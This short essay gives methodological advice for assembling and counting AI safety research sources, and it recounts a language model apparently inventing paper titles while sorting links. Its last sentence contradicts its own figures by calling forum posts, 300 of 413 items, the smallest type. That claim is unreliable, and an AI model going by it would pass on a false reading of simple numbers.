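Researchers should list every source and the dates covered before they start labeling. The list should include each company's main blog, its research blogs, its paper index and the place where it keeps system cards. If readers point out a missing blog, the researchers can add the equivalent sources for every company and publish a new version.

Someone also has to check that the documents exist. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found three entries with correct links but apparently invented titles, and a listed critique whose link was a placeholder. The team had used a language model to help sort more than 3,000 links, and the commenter suspected that the model had made these up. A link checker can catch dead links, but a person or program also has to compare each title with the linked page. Saving a copy of every page would let others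 repeat the labeling after posts have changed.

Different versions of the same research should share one record. A program can suggest matches by comparing authors, titles and text, and a person can decide the uncertain ones. The team could date the research by its first public version and label the most complete one. Some posts will need two records, because a long post may contain one idea that became a paper and another that didn't.

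Studies should report a separate total for each type of document. A study might report 101 conference papers, 300 forum posts and 12 system cards as relevant, and say how many of the posts later became papers. Readers could then decide how to weight each type. A single total of 413 would hide the fact that most of the items are forum posts, the smallest of the three types of document.
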